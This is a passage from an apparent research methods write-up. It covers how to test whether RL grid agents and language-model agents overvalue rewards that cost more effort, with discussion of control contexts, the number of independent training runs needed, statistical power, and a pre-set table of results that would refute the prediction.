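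The experiment therefore needs a control context with neutral text of the same length. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) uses such a control to test for sunk-cost effects. It gives models ready-made records of failed searches of different lengths and measures how often they switch strategy. Its control contexts contain neutral documents from the same simulated world that don't mention the answer. Swapping the tools' names in the original record would be another useful control, because it would show whether the model follows its training or the text.

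### How many agents the test needs

The number of independently trained agents determines how much the experiment can show. Suppose seven of ten agents always choose red and three always choose blue. The experiment then has only ten independent results, however many choices the experimenter records from each agent. The 95% interval for the share choosing red runs from about 35% to 93%, which includes 50%, or no preference. If the experimenter recorded 1,000 choices from each agent and treated all 10,000 as independent, the interval would wrongly shrink to 70% plus or minus 0.9 percentage points.

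Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls treating repeated measurements from one training run as independent samples pseudoreplication, and recommends reducing each run to one number before calculating any statistics. For language models, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise treats the training run as the unit of analysis and different prompts as repeated measurements of one model. Bose's 160 responses per condition are enough to describe gpt-oss-120B, but they can't show how often the same training would produce a model without a sunk-cost effect.

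A few runs can be very misleading. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained the same algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a run's random events, and then split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' results differed significantly.

More recent work has the same problem when runs either succeed or fail completely, much as an agent here may always choose red or always choose blue. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a learning program that averaged −178.6 over three runs but −144.9 over ten, because two of the three runs happened to fail. In CRAX, the 95% interval averaged about 40% of the mean with three runs and 22% with five. On two tasks, though, it was wider with 20 runs than with three, because the first three happened to give similar results.

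Krishnamachari suggests at least 10 runs and considers 30 comfortable. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that even 30 can be too few when results are skewed. In one of its examples, about 5% of DQN runs performed very badly, so a sample of 10 had a 60% chance of missing them all.

The number of runs this test needs depends on the smallest bias that matters. A reasonable threshold is 0.02, a fifth of one step's penalty. If the gap between the agents' estimates has a standard deviation of 0.1, the experimenter could estimate the indifference payoff to within about 0.01 with 100 pairs of twins at each of five red payoffs. A pilot with 30 pairs would give a better estimate of the standard deviation. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explain in *How Many Random Seeds?* how to use such an estimate to choose the number of runs.

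Choices at equal payoffs are less informative. If both twins choose the same colour, one has chosen the costly door and the other the cheap one, so the pair doesn't favour either. Among the remaining pairs, the experimenter would need about 30 to detect a preference if 75% of them favour the costly door, 90 if 65% do and 200 if 60% do. (These figures give an 80% chance of a significant result.)

The grid experiment would still take little compute. The three free or equal-time versions, the step penalty, the seven later conditions and the running-average check make 12 conditions. With 100 pairs in each, and the extra payoffs for the step penalty and the running average, these would require 4,000 runs. At 100,000 steps each, the runs would total 400 million steps, fewer than the 500 million in a single CRAX run.

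Language models cost far more to train, which limits the number of runs more tightly. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three reinforcement-learning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model reached success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%. The tool test may need more than three runs despite this small spread. Rewarding success keeps those runs similar, but the tool training doesn't determine which of two equally good tools a model chooses, so that choice could vary more between runs.

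If the difference between paired copies had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, detecting an average difference of 10 points would take about 20 pairs, and estimating it to within 5 points would take about 35. The exact test that Schulz used calculates how often a result this strong would occur if each pair's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. With five pairs, its p-value can't fall below 0.0625, even if all five differences are in the same direction, so reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least six pairs.

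### Results that would refute the prediction

Before training begins, the experimenters should fix the main measure, the threshold and the rule for excluding agents that fail to learn. The main measure would be the indifference payoff in the step-penalty condition after 5,000 openings of each door. The possible results have different consequences:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The 95% interval for the bias towards red lies entirely below 0.02, and the test detects the built-in bias of the running-average agents | The prediction fails for these agents |
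| The agents reliably prefer blue | The prediction fails, and shared estimates are a likely cause |
| The agents prefer red just as much when all the steps are free | Time causes the preference, and the claim about cost fails |
| The agents prefer red only when costly routes lead to larger prizes | The agents use cost as evidence about the prize |
| The agents prefer red after 100 openings but not after 5,000 | The preference comes from incomplete learning |
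| The agents overvalue red by more than 0.02 under the step penalty and at equal time, but not with time only | The prediction holds, in the same form as in the starlings |

Under this threshold, a very small bias would count as a failure. For example, the rule that carries value forward produced a bias of 0.008 in the earlier calculation.

Even if the prediction failed in small grid agents, it could still hold for language models, which also learn from what people have written about effort and reward. It would fail for language models if, in a fresh context, the copies with linked costs chose the long-route tool at most 5 percentage points more often than their twins did. If the copies preferred that tool only when they could read the original record, the preference would come from reading the record rather than from the costs they incurred in training.
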